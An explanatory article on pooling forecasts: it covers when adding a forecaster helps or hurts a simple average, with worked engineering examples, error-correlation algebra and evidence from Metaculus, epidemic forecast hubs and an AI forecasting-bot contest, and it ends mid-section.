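# When adding forecasts to a pool helps, and how simple averaging mishandles outliers

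## What a pooled forecast is and why pooling usually helps

A pooled forecast combines several forecasts of the same quantity or event into one. *Forecast combinations*, a review by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), covers pooling in fields that include retail, energy, economics and epidemiology. In all of them, someone who already has a few forecasts, say of next year's inflation, may need to decide whether to add another. The new forecast often improves the pool, or does harm that cancels out in the average, but sometimes it makes the pool much worse, which many people assume can't happen. Telling these cases apart takes mostly school algebra.

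In 1906, visitors to a cattle show in Plymouth guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, reported that the median of 787 legible guesses was 1207 lb and the true weight was 1198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the worksheets and corrected the median to 1208 lb and the true weight to 1197 lb. The mean guess was also 1197 lb, so it had no error. One contest proves little, but Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, also found a benefit from pooling. They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using the past errors of each, and found that the composite could have a lower average squared error than either set. By the time of Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, the literature had grown to more than 200 items. Clemen called its results "virtually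 unanimous" in showing that combining forecasts raises accuracy and that simple methods often perform well compared with complex ones.

### The terms

A *pool* is the set of forecasts that someone combines. A *member* is one forecast in the pool, or the person or model that produced it. If three engineers estimate that a bridge repair will take 50, 60 and 100 days, those three estimates are the pool. A *pooling rule* is the formula that turns them into one number. The *simple average*, which gives each member equal weight, is 70 days, and the median, or middle estimate, is 60.

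Yaniv (2012) treats an estimate as the sum of the truth, a constant bias and a random error. Suppose an engineer's estimate is 3 days short on one repair and 5 days short on the next. The average miss, 4 days short, is the *bias*, and the 1-day difference from that average on each repair is the *random error*. (Two repairs are far too few to separate the two in practice, but they keep the arithmetic simple.) *Mean squared error* is the average of the squared misses, here (9 + 25)/2 = 17, which equals the squared bias, 16, plus the average squared random error, 1. Squaring also gives large misses extra weight, so a miss of 20 days counts four times as much as a miss of 10.

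A forecast of a yes-or-no event is a probability, and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The *Brier score* is the mean squared error of such forecasts, so lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in choosing which days to carry an umbrella.

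The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 80% is odds of 4, or 4 to 1. The *log odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is about 1.39 for 80%, zero for 50%, and about −1.39 for 20%. One pooling rule, the *log-odds mean*, averages the forecasts' log odds and converts the result back to a probability. For forecasts of 50% and 90%, which are odds of 1 and 9, the log-odds mean gives odds of 3 (the geometric mean of 1 and 9), or a probability of 75%. The simple average of the two forecasts is 70%.

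### How errors cancel

Two engineers estimate that a repair will take 60 and 90 days, and it takes 70. The first estimate is 10 days too low and the second is 20 days too high. Their average, 75, is only 5 days too high, because the first error offsets part of the second. If the estimates had been 80 and 90, the errors would have been the same size but both too high, so neither would have offset the other and the average, 85, would have been off by 15 days.

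Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, say that two estimates "bracket" the truth when they fall on opposite sides of it. The average of the two estimates then misses by less than the two judges do on average. In the paper's experiments, many people failed to see this and thought that averaging two judges would do no better than the typical judge. The mistake is understandable because they would be right without bracketing, at least when error is measured as plain distance. In the second case, for example, the 15-day miss is exactly the mean of 10 and 20.

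Forecasts bracket the truth less often than one would like. Wang and colleagues point out that forecasters tend to draw on overlapping information and similar methods, and so tend to miss on the same side. *Error correlation* is the extent to which two forecasters are wrong in the same direction on the same questions. If two engineers both ignore winter weather, they will both estimate too few days for winter repairs, and the average of their estimates will also be too low.

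### The identity of average error and spread

The gain from averaging has an exact size. Define the *spread* of a pool as the average squared distance between its members and their own mean. The estimates of 60 and 90 each lie 15 days from their mean of 75, so their spread is 225. Then, for any pool and any outcome:

**squared error of the simple average = members' average squared error − spread**

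In the example, the members' squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. Subtracting the spread of 225 leaves 25, the square of the pool's 5-day miss.

The proof splits each member's miss into two steps, from the member to the pool's mean and from the mean to the truth. Squaring the sum of the two steps and averaging over the members gives the spread, plus the pool's squared error, plus a cross term. The cross term is zero because it multiplies the pool's miss by the members' average deviation from their own mean, and deviations above and below a mean always balance. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) sets out the same algebra for unequal weights, which works as long as the weights sum to one. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) derives the identity from Pythagoras' theorem, with the members' error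 as the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle and the pool's error and the spread as the other two sides. The pool's error therefore can't exceed the members' error, because no side of a right-angled triangle is longer than the hypotenuse.

The result has different names in different fields. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for groups of neural networks and called the spread "ambiguity". They noted that anyone can compute the spread before the outcome is known. Since the pool's squared error cannot be negative, the members' average squared error must be at least as large as the spread. Estimates of 60 and 90 days have an average squared error of at least 225, however long the repair takes. A small spread does not imply small errors, because members that agree closely may all be wrong together. Krogh and Vedelsby also remark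 that a million identical networks hold no more information than one.

Management readers may know the identity better as the diversity prediction theorem. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, illustrates it with seven experts' predictions of the first dozen picks in the 2005 draft of American football players. Summed over the twelve players, the experts' squared errors ranged from 75 to 235 and averaged 137.3. The predictions' squared spread around their average was 102.9, so the averaged prediction had a squared error of 34.4, less than half that of the best expert. Page adds that a crowd does not always beat its best member.

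The identity also holds for probabilities, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), a study of pooled AI forecasts, gives it for yes-or-no questions. If two members forecast 60% and 90% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The spread is 0.0225, and the pooled forecast of 75% has a squared error of 0.0625, the average error minus the spread. The two forecasts cannot bracket the outcome of a single question, because the outcome is either 0 or 1 and no probability lies outside that range. Pooling still helps because squaring gives extra weight to large errors, so the middle forecast has a smaller squared error than the two forecasts have on average.

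All this depends on using squared error with the simple average. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, complain that researchers often cite the identity as the reason all pools work, although in this form it fails for other pooling rules and other measures of error. It fails for the median, for example, if the estimates are 60, 60 and 90 days and the repair takes 90. The median is 60, so its squared error is 900, while the members' squared errors average only 600. The simple average is 70, with a squared error of 400. *Aggregating for accuracy*, a blog post on the philosophy of pooling, proves that for any way of combining estimates other than the simple average, there is some possible truth at which the combination does worse than the members do on average. This is a weaker recommendation than it may sound, because the truth in question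 may be one that nobody has reason to expect, and a rule that loses there may still do better in the cases that arise.

### What the identity does not guarantee

Return to the repair that takes 70 days and the estimates of 60 and 90. A third engineer now offers 130.

| Pool | Simple average | Members' average squared error | Spread | Pool's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 90 | 75 | 250 | 225 | 25 |
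| 60, 90, 130 | 93.3 | 1,367 | 822 | 544 |

*(Figures rounded.)*

The spread has more than tripled, but the pool's squared error is now more than twenty times what it was, even though the identity subtracts spread from the members' average error. The newcomer's forecast was so far off that it raised that average error by more than it raised the spread. Both terms come from the same numbers, so nobody can raise one while holding the other fixed. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* has a similar case in which the spread grows from 0.04 to 0.14 and the squared error from 0.0025 to 0.1056. Whether spread causes accuracy is disputed.

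The guarantee still holds for the larger pool, whose squared error of 544 is well below its members' average of 1,367. But adding the third estimate raised that average considerably. The identity compares a pool only with its own members, so it can't be used to tell whether a pool of three will beat a pool of two. That depends on how accurate the third estimate is and how far its errors overlap with those of the estimates already in the pool.

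The identity also doesn't guarantee that a pool will beat its best member. The pair 60 and 90 did, with a squared error of 25 against 100, but the pool of three did worse than both its best member and the engineer who said 90. The average member's error is what one should expect from picking a member at random, so a guarantee of doing no worse than that is useful to someone with no idea which engineer to trust, and much less useful to someone with good grounds for trusting one of them.

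The practical case for pooling therefore rests largely on its record, which is better than one would expect from the algebra alone. In the M-competition, a 1982 contest between forecasting methods on 1,001 time series, the simple average outperformed the individual methods, according to Wang and colleagues. Clemen adds that the combined forecasts did well on most types of series. Two of the explanations that Wang and colleagues list fit the arithmetic above. First, forecasters often hold partial information that overlaps incompletely, so they don't all make the same errors. Second, the world sometimes changes abruptly, as when a new tax alters what people buy. Some models adapt quickly and others slowly, so a mixture limits the damage from choosing the wrong one. Wang and colleagues also warn that inaccurate members can make a combination worse.

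### Two ways simple pooling fails

A simple average gives a wild guess as much weight as a careful forecast. If the engineer who said 130 had never seen the bridge, the estimate would still count for a third of the pool and raise the average from 75 to 93. A guess of 190 would have raised it another 20 days. Galton objected to averages for this reason in 1907, citing juries that set damages as one example. He wrote that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". His biographer Karl Pearson quotes the remark with approval in the chapter *Statistical Investigations* of the *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*. Galton proposed using the median instead. When a correspondent observed that the mean had come closer than the median to the weight of the ox, Galton still defended the median in *Ballot Box* (1907), arguing that a majority of the voters would reject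 any other figure as too high or too low.

The opposite failure is to dilute or drop a forecast based on information the other members lack. Suppose four engineers estimate 60 days from the plans, while a fifth has climbed under the bridge, found a cracked bearing and estimates 120. The simple average is 72, which includes only 12 of the 60 extra days, and the median is 60, which includes none.

Dilution can happen even when no forecast is an outlier. Suppose three people start at 50% on some event, and each then sees a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their simple average is 70%, but someone who had seen all three pieces would multiply the three 7-to-3 odds together and get about 93%. *Extremizing* means pushing a pooled probability away from 50% or a base rate to try to recover the information lost in averaging.

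The guess of 130 days and the inspector's 120 are both *outliers*, forecasts far from the rest of their pool. A simple average gives one too much weight and the other too little, and the numbers alone are not enough to tell which is which.

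## When one more forecast lowers the error and when it raises it

Suppose four engineers estimate how long each bridge repair in a county will take, and a fifth offers to join them. A poor forecast can help by luck on a single repair, so the errors below are averages over many repairs.

### The floor on a pool's error

Start with engineers who are all equally good. Each has a mean squared error of s, and any two have an error correlation of r, so the product of their errors averages rs. The error of a simple average is the mean of its members' errors. Squaring the mean of n errors gives n² products, all divided by n². Of these products, n are an engineer's error times itself, and they average s. The other n(n − 1) multiply the errors of two different engineers, and they average rs. Adding them up gives

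**pool's mean squared error = s(1 + (n − 1)r)/n**

If s is 100, which means a typical miss of 10 days, and r is 0.5, the pool's error falls like this:

| Engineers in the pool | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 100 | 75 | 62.5 | 55 | 50.5 |

Adding the second engineer lowers the error by 25, and adding the last ninety lowers it by 4.5 in total. No number of engineers will bring it below 50, which is rs, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share. Suppose each engineer's error has a shared part, such as a late steel delivery that nobody foresaw, and a private part, such as a slip in arithmetic, each with a mean square of 50. Averaging n engineers' forecasts reduces the mean square of the private part to 50/n and leaves the shared part unchanged.

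*Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives n/(1 + (n − 1)r) as the number of independent judges equivalent to n correlated ones. Four of these engineers are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. Käso (2020), in *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations*, extends the algebra to members who are not equally good. The pool's error is then 1/n times the members' average squared error plus (n − 1)/n times the average product of different members' errors. In a pool of ten, the products already get 90% of the weight.

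The gains also fade at a rate that depends only on the number of members. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, show that going from n members to n + 1 lowers the error by s(1 − r)/(n(n + 1)). Relative to the gain from the second member, this is 2/(n(n + 1)). So the eleventh member of any such pool lowers the error by only 1.8% as much as the second did. A high correlation makes every gain smaller by the same proportion, so the gains don't fade any faster.

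Diebold and colleagues also prove something I would not have guessed from the derivation

The formula still holds when the members differ in accuracy and in how far their errors overlap. Let s be the members' average mean squared error, and r the average product of two members' errors divided by s. The formula then gives the exact average mean squared error of all the pools of n that can be drawn from the group. For US economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, r is an estimated 0.80 to 0.84 for forecasts of growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. Averaging any number of similar economists' forecasts would therefore cut the mean squared error of a growth forecast by no more than a fifth.

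Since r cannot exceed 1, adding a member drawn at random from the same group never raises the expected error. In that sense, the belief that more forecasts are better is right. But someone building a pool is usually considering a particular forecast rather than a random one.

### The admission rule

Let V be the mean squared error of a pool of n members with equal weights, and v the newcomer's. Let c be the average product of the newcomer's errors and the members' errors. (The product with the pool's own error has the same average, because the pool's error is the mean of the members' errors.) Once the newcomer joins, the new pool's error is n times the old pool's error plus the newcomer's, all divided by n + 1. Squaring and averaging gives

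**new mean squared error = (n²V + 2nc + v)/(n + 1)²**

which is less than V only if

**v + 2nc < (2n + 1)V**

Perrone and Cooper (1992) derived this rule for averages of neural networks in *When Networks Disagree*. They proposed ordering the networks from most to least accurate, testing each in turn, and skipping any that failed.

If a new forecast's errors are unrelated to the pool's, c is zero, and adding the forecast lowers the error as long as v is less than 2n + 1 times V. For a pool of four, the newcomer's mean squared error can be almost nine times the pool's, which makes its typical miss almost three times as large. Overlap between the errors lowers this limit quickly, because the rule multiplies c by 2n. In a pool of four, raising c by 10 lowers the limit on v by 80.

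Adding a forecast that is more accurate than the pool always lowers the pool's mean squared error. The average product of two sets of errors can't exceed the geometric mean of their mean squared errors, so if v is below V, c is also below V, and the left side of the inequality must be smaller than the right. Only a forecast less accurate than the pool can raise the error on average, but many forecasts fit that description because a pool is often more accurate than most of its members.

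### The best weight

Nobody has to give the newcomer an equal share. Suppose the newcomer gets weight w and the old pool, unchanged inside, gets 1 − w. The mean squared error is then (1 − w)²V + 2w(1 − w)c + w²v. As w changes this traces a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point is at

**w = (V − c)/(V + v − 2c)**

The denominator is the average squared gap between the newcomer's forecast and the pool's, so it is positive unless the two always agree. The newcomer should therefore get a positive weight only if c is less than V. For a given c, the newcomer's own accuracy affects the size of the weight but not whether it is positive. If the newcomer's typical error is twice the pool's, it should get some weight when the correlation between their errors is below 0.5.

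The U-shaped error curve is symmetric about the best weight. The error is V when w is zero, so it returns to V when w is twice the best weight. Any weight between those two points lowers the error, and any larger weight raises it. An equal share, 1/(n + 1), therefore helps only if the best weight is more than half that share, which is equivalent to the admission rule.

If c is greater than V, the formula gives the newcomer a negative weight. The newcomer tends to miss in the same direction as the pool, but by more, so in principle the pool could improve by moving away from the newcomer's forecast. If negative weights are ruled out, the best weight for the newcomer is zero.

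One can also choose all the members' weights at once, instead of holding the old pool fixed. Perrone and Cooper put the average product of each pair's errors into a square table, or matrix, and invert it. Each member's weight is its row total in the inverse, divided by the sum of all the inverse's entries. If the errors are uncorrelated and have no bias, each weight is proportional to one over that member's mean squared error. Near-duplicate members make the inverse unstable, so small mistakes in the original matrix can produce very bad weights. Perrone and Cooper advise removing near-duplicates first.

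### Five newcomers to a pool of four

The four engineers from the first table have a pooled error of 62.5. Five people apply to join them. With equal shares, a fifth member would get 0.2.

| Newcomer | v | c | Pool's error at weight 0.2 | Best weight | Pool's error at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, with the same correlation | 100 | 50 | 60 | 0.2 | 60 |
| Exact copy of a member | 100 | 62.5 | 64 | 0 | 62.5 |
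| Weaker but uncorrelated | 225 | 0 | 49 | 0.217 | 48.9 |
| Weak and correlated | 400 | 100 | 88 | 0 | 62.5 |
| Uncorrelated wild guesser | 900 | 0 | 76 | 0.065 | 58.4 |

*(Weights below zero not allowed. Figures rounded.)*

The weaker but uncorrelated engineer typically misses by 15 days, against 10 for the others, but adding their forecast still lowers the error to 49. That is below the floor of 50, so adding this one engineer lowers the error more than adding any number of engineers like the original four.

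The copy is as accurate as anyone in the pool, but adding it makes the pool worse because one engineer now has two votes out of five and the other three have less say than before. A forecast that isn't a copy can also have this effect. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, looked for the largest loss from using a simple average instead of the best weights, when members are equally accurate and neither their error correlations nor their best weights are negative. With three members, the worst case has two whose errors are uncorrelated and a third whose errors correlate at 0.5 with both. If each has a mean squared error of 100, averaging the first two gives an error of 50, and adding the third raises it to 55.6, a loss of 11%. With four members, the largest loss is 25%, which requires two extra forecasts that duplicate each other. These are extreme cases.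 If the first two members' errors correlate at 0.3, the largest loss with three members falls below 6%. So when forecasters are similarly accurate, adding one bad forecast seldom raises the error much.

An inaccurate newcomer can harm the pool's accuracy much more. The weak and correlated engineer's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each member's, the same as the equal newcomer's. But the engineer's typical miss is 20 days, so the average product of errors is 100 instead of 50, well above V. The correlation alone would not distinguish the two newcomers.

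The wild guesser, who typically misses by 30 days, raises the pool's error from 62.5 to 76 when weighted equally. With a weight of about 0.065, the same forecasts lower it to 58.4, which is better than adding another good engineer would achieve. So a forecast can contain information and still do harm when averaged equally. In a pool of eight or more engineers like the original four, adding the wild guesser lowers the error even with equal weights. For a pool of ten, it falls from 55 to 52.9. Adding the weak and correlated engineer with equal weight does not lower the error at any pool size.

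"Wild guesser" is a slightly unfair name, because few forecasters make errors unrelated to the pool's. If a late steel delivery adds 20 days that none of the four engineers foresaw, all their estimates fall short. To have a c of zero, a newcomer must not be caught out by the same surprises, however noisy the newcomer's estimates are in other ways. Someone who drew numbers from a hat would be caught out by them too. If the pool already makes good use of what its members know, so that nobody could predict its errors from its forecasts, a number from a hat has a c equal to V and a best weight of zero. Given an equal vote and a v of 900, that number would raise the pool's error to 96.

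This is consistent with the theorem that adding a random forecast never raises the error on average. If the four engineers and the wild guesser form one group and one of the five is left out at random, the pool of the remaining four has an average error of 87.5. Bringing back the missing person lowers it to 76. Four times out of five, the missing person is an engineer, whose return dilutes the wild guesser's forecast. When the wild guesser is the one missing, the return raises the error from 62.5 to 76.

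### What the arithmetic assumes

The admission rule depends on squared error. A contractor who pays a fixed penalty for each day late might prefer to measure error in days without squaring it, which would change the cut-offs above. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) also use squared error in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* and acknowledge that using average absolute error can change their conclusions.

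The forecasts don't have to be unbiased, because V, v and c include any bias. If two engineers both underestimate by 8 days on average, that bias adds 64 to the average product of their errors. Averaging their estimates won't remove the bias, but adding 8 days to each estimate will if the bias is known and steady.

The rule also assumes that the three quantities are known and stable. An engineer's recorded v is out of date once the engineer learns to allow for winter weather, and a county's switch from steel bridges to concrete may change the mistakes its engineers have in common. Even when nothing changes, v and c must be estimated from past forecasts, and a short record gives poor estimates of both.

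### A skilled member or a different one

A pool's error is easier to judge against an alternative. Davis-Stober and colleagues call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' judgments has an expected squared error no larger than that of a single member picked at random. Members need not be equally likely to be picked, so the definition covers a manager who tries to pick the best engineer and sometimes succeeds.

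Suppose one engineer typically misses by 6 days and another by 14, and their errors are uncorrelated. Their mean squared errors are 36 and 196, and the simple average of their forecasts has a mean squared error of 58. A manager who picks one engineer by coin toss can expect 116, and has to pick the better one more than 86% of the time to beat the simple average. If the manager is right 90% of the time, the expected error is 52, so the simple average does not meet the definition of a wise crowd. But Davis-Stober and colleagues show that there is always some set of weights, fixed in advance, that makes the crowd wise. One such set weights each engineer by the chance of being picked. Here those weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and they give an error of about 31.

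They conclude that a weighted average is almost always preferable to selecting one member, even if the members are biased, unless one can identify the best member for certain. Käso gives a rough test for that exception, which applies to unbiased forecasts with positively correlated errors. In a large pool, the simple average beats even the best member if the average error correlation is below the best member's mean squared error divided by the worst member's. If those errors are 80 and 100, the correlation has to be below 0.8. If they are 20 and 100, it has to be below 0.2, and the best member may well be more accurate than the average.

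A wise crowd in this sense can still be wrong by a wide margin. Davis-Stober and colleagues re-analysed a sports-betting experiment in which the experimenters gave people information that increased their bias. The pooled predictions were not particularly accurate, but they improved on the individuals' predictions in every condition.

They define the wisest group as the one whose accuracy most exceeds that of its own members, and they find that the best judge to add is "maximally different from others", ideally someone whose judgments are negatively correlated with theirs. They compare this to buying an asset that does well when the rest of a portfolio does badly. But under equal weights, a group's lead over its members equals its spread, which a bad newcomer can also raise. The wild guesser raised the spread from 37.5 to 184 while the pool got worse. The admission rule is based on the pool's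 own error, which is what matters to a manager who wants accurate forecasts.

Davis-Stober and colleagues express no general preference between a highly skilled newcomer and a weaker one who thinks differently. Their framework measures how much of one quality is needed to make up for less of the other. In the pool of four, it can take a lot of skill to make up for correlated errors. The weaker but uncorrelated engineer, who typically misses by 15 days, lowered the pool's error to 49. An engineer whose errors correlate at 0.5 with each member's would need a typical miss of only 5 days to do the same. The two are equally valuable under equal weights, but equal averaging hides most of what a very good forecaster can contribute. If the manager can choose the weights freely, the skilled engineer's best weight is 1, so the manager should drop the other four and accept an error of 25.

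Negatively correlated errors are also rare in practice. Elliott examined 1,229 pairs of economists who had forecast US output in the Survey of Professional Forecasters and found only one pair with negatively correlated errors and few with a correlation below 0.4. Besides overlapping information, he points to unforeseeable shocks, which affect every forecaster's error. Käso shows that the average error correlation in a pool of n can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), so two engineers can have exactly opposite errors, but the average correlation among eleven can't be below −0.1. In most pools, a "different" member is therefore one whose errors are less positively correlated with the others' errors than usual.

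*Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports a 1978 result by Hogarth, who measured a judge's skill by the correlation between judgments and outcomes. He found that adding experts who lower the average correlation among the group's judgments helps more than adding the most skilled experts available. For example, if a judge with a skill of 0.6 is paired with one whose skill is 0.7, and their judgments correlate at 0.8, the pair's skill is 0.69. If the partner's skill is 0.5 but the correlation is 0.2, the pair's skill is 0.71.

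The best mix of forecasters also depends on the size of the pool. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* models forecasters of different types. Those of the same type are equally accurate and overlap more with each other than with those of other types. In small groups the most accurate type should be in the majority, and in large groups the type whose members overlap least should dominate. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* (2015) finds that the trade-off between accuracy and diversity is linear in large groups.

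A simpler case, with no mixing of types, shows why team size matters. Suppose a county can hire engineers from one of two firms and will average their estimates. At the first firm, each engineer has a mean squared error of 100, and the product of two engineers' errors averages 80. At the second, the figures are 150 and 40. The first firm is better for a single estimate and slightly better for a pair, with an error of 90 against 95. With three engineers, the second firm is better, with an error of about 77 against 87. As teams grow very large, the error approaches 80 for the first firm and 40 for the second.

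## How accuracy changes as the pool grows

A pool can grow by adding forecasters at random from one group, or by adding them in order from best to worst. Adding forecasters at random never raises the expected error of a simple average, as the last section explained. Adding them from best to worst can lower the error at first and then raise it.

The same people can produce both results. Suppose a county employs 100 engineers. Ten are as good as the four in the last section. Each has a mean squared error of 100, and the errors of any two of them have an average product of 50. The other ninety are like the weak and correlated newcomer. Each has a mean squared error of 400, and the average product of a weak engineer's errors with another engineer's is 100 if the other engineer is good and 200 if the other is weak.

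| Engineers in the pool | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 370 | 275 | 228 | 199 | 190 | 184 | 182 |
| Best first | 100 | 75 | 62.5 | 55 | 119 | 165 | 182 |

*(Mean squared error of the simple average. Figures rounded.)*

Both rows end at 182 because both pools then contain all 100 engineers. A manager who saw only the random row would reasonably conclude that the county should use all of them, but the resulting forecast would have more than three times the error of the best ten.

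### Comparing questions with many and few forecasters

Metaculus is a website that pools people's forecasts of future events into a "community prediction". For yes-or-no questions, this is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The simplest way to study pool size is to compare questions that attracted many forecasters with questions that attracted few, as the table does for 626 yes-or-no questions that took less than a year to resolve. It uses the community prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life, because late news both attracts forecasters and makes the answer easier to guess.

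| Forecasters | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 2–7 | 0.196 |
| 8–11 | 0.196 |
| 12–15 | 0.180 |
| 16–22 | 0.198 |
| 23–31 | 0.174 |
| 32–45 | 0.170 |
| 46–63 | 0.168 |
| 64–90 | 0.172 |
| 91–127 | 0.133 |
| 128–181 | 0.150 |

On a fitted line, the Brier score falls by 0.012 with each doubling of the number of forecasters. At that rate, going from 8 forecasters to 128 would lower the score by 0.048, roughly the difference between a calibrated forecaster who always says 73% and one who always says 82%. But the 95% confidence interval for the change per doubling runs from a decrease of 0.026 to an increase of 0.002, so the results on these questions are also consistent with pool size having no effect.

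Even a clear trend would be hard to interpret, because popular questions may be easier. A calibrated forecast of 95% has an expected Brier score of 0.0475, compared with 0.24 for a calibrated forecast of 60%. If popular questions more often have a near-certain answer, their scores will be lower however many people forecast.

Metaculus questions with more forecasters are more likely to end with a near-certain forecast. In one set of questions, the final forecast was below 5% or above 95% for 21% of those with at least 8 forecasters, and for 49% of those with at least 256. Small random samples of forecasters also scored better on popular questions than samples of the same size did on less popular ones, so pool size can't explain the difference. Excluding the near-certain questions removed nearly all of that advantage.

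Dropping forecasts below 10% or above 90% from the 626 questions makes the relationship between pool size and accuracy much less orderly. Questions with 64 to 90 forecasters then have an average score of 0.226, worse than the 0.216 for questions with 2 to 7.

The bias can also make larger pools look worse, when a hard problem attracts more forecasters. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* describes a pool of about three models on average. The only time all four teams contributed was during the first Omicron wave, when the pool performed worst. That wave may have been harder to forecast with any number of models, so comparing it with other periods doesn't show that the fourth model did harm. The paper draws no conclusion about pool size.

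One remedy is to follow each question as its forecasters arrive. On 163 of the Metaculus questions, which ended up with 32 to 90 forecasters, the average Brier score fell like this:

| Forecasters so far | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.236 | 0.232 | 0.197 | 0.193 | 0.179 |

About two-thirds of the improvement came by the eighth forecaster. Timing can explain some of it, since the thirty-second forecaster may have read news that didn't exist when the second one answered. Question popularity can't explain the improvement, because the questions are the same at every pool size.

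There is not much sign that later forecasters copied the median, which would also have limited how much they added. Copying should have narrowed the range of forecasts, but the middle half spanned about 21 percentage points both when a question had 8 forecasters and when it had 32.

### Resampling forecasters on the same question

Another approach is to take a question with many forecasters and estimate how well the pool would have done with fewer. For each Metaculus question with at least 150 early forecasters, one can draw 5, 10, 20 or 50 of those forecasters at random, compute the community prediction they would have produced, and score it. The average score over 5,000 draws of the same size gives one point on the question's curve of score against pool size. Because each curve covers a single question, differences in difficulty between questions can't create a trend.

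On average, larger samples scored better, and the gains continued well past 50 forecasters. Doubling from 100 to 200 gave almost as large a percentage improvement as doubling from 20 to 40. The variance of the scores between draws also fell steeply at first, but changed little beyond about 30 forecasters. The exact numbers depended on which questions and forecasts the analysis included, so the overall shape of the curve is more reliable than any single figure.

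As the pool grows, accuracy keeps improving for longer than simple averaging would explain. With a simple average, the error that pooling can remove shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so doubling from 100 to 200 should help only about a fifth as much as doubling from 20 to 40. The community prediction isn't a simple average and need not follow this rule exactly, but much of the difference is probably because larger samples are more likely to include recent forecasts. A sample of five may contain only people who answered weeks ago, while a sample of 100 almost certainly contains some who answered recently, and the community prediction gives those people extra weight.

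On one question, larger samples scored worse rather than better. This happened because they nearly always included forecasts from around 10 March, which were further from the truth than forecasts from 25 February.

Together, these comparisons suggest that average accuracy improves quickly up to about ten forecasters and slowly after that, though none of them gives a precise stopping point. If the questions are similar, a Metaculus reader could reasonably trust a community prediction with ten forecasters almost as much as one with thirty.

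Resampling only estimates the effect of adding people like those already in the pool. If a platform recruits forecasters by advertising a question on social media, the newcomers may know less about the subject than its regular users, and a curve drawn from the regular users can't predict how the newcomers will affect the pool's accuracy.

### Epidemic models: average accuracy and reliability

Epidemic forecasting offers a cleaner test because teams submit forecasts on a fixed schedule. In the United States, forecast hubs collect these forecasts each week and publish a pooled version. In *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024) used five sets of these forecasts, covering influenza-like illness, influenza hospital admissions, and COVID-19 cases, admissions and deaths. Each set had 15 to 23 models with nearly complete records. They scored every possible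 equally weighted combination of models at each pool size.

Larger pools were more accurate on average, but the gains soon became small. Every pool of more than three models beat a naive baseline forecast. When pools for influenza admissions grew from four models to seven, their average performance improved by 2%, while the interquartile range of their scores (the width of the middle half) shrank by 56.5%.

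Going from four models to seven mostly made the pooled forecast more reliable. Someone who chooses four models without knowing which are good may pick a poor combination, but with seven the choice matters much less. A health department that will publish only one pooled forecast might well want the three extra models for that reason, even if the average gain in accuracy is negligible.

Some of the narrowing is automatic, because large pools drawn from a short list share many members. With 21 influenza admission models, two random pools of four share 0.8 models on average, and two random pools of seven share 2.3. Only one pool of 21 is possible, so the range at that size must be zero.

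Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, acknowledge this overlap but also found narrowing at small sizes, where many pools had no models in common. They recombined forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France, over 52 weekly forecast dates from March 2021. Accuracy usually improved most between two and four models, then levelled off or improved slowly, although for deaths in Poland moderate gains continued for longer. They recommend collecting about four to six models and taking an unweighted median.

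That advice suits a group of reasonably competent models. Becker and colleagues point out that theirs included no clearly poor models and no near-copies, so their error curves were unlikely to turn upward. Fox and colleagues did see signs of an upturn when, instead of drawing models at random, they chose the combination with the best past record for each pool size. The selected pool of four performed about as well as the hub's published pool of all models, and adding more models to the selected pool often made it worse.

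### Going down a ranking of AI forecasters

The clearest example of accuracy changing direction as the pool grows comes from a Metaculus contest for AI forecasting programs, or bots. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the results for spring 2026, when 173 bots entered and ten professional forecasters answered a subset of the same questions. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

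The contest compared teams with a head-to-head score. For each question, the score divides the probability the bot team gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, takes the natural logarithm and multiplies by 100. Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave the outcome 60% and the bots gave it 57%, the bots score about −5. The exact cut-offs in the last section apply to squared error and don't carry over to this score, but a pool can still gain or lose from a new member for the same reasons.

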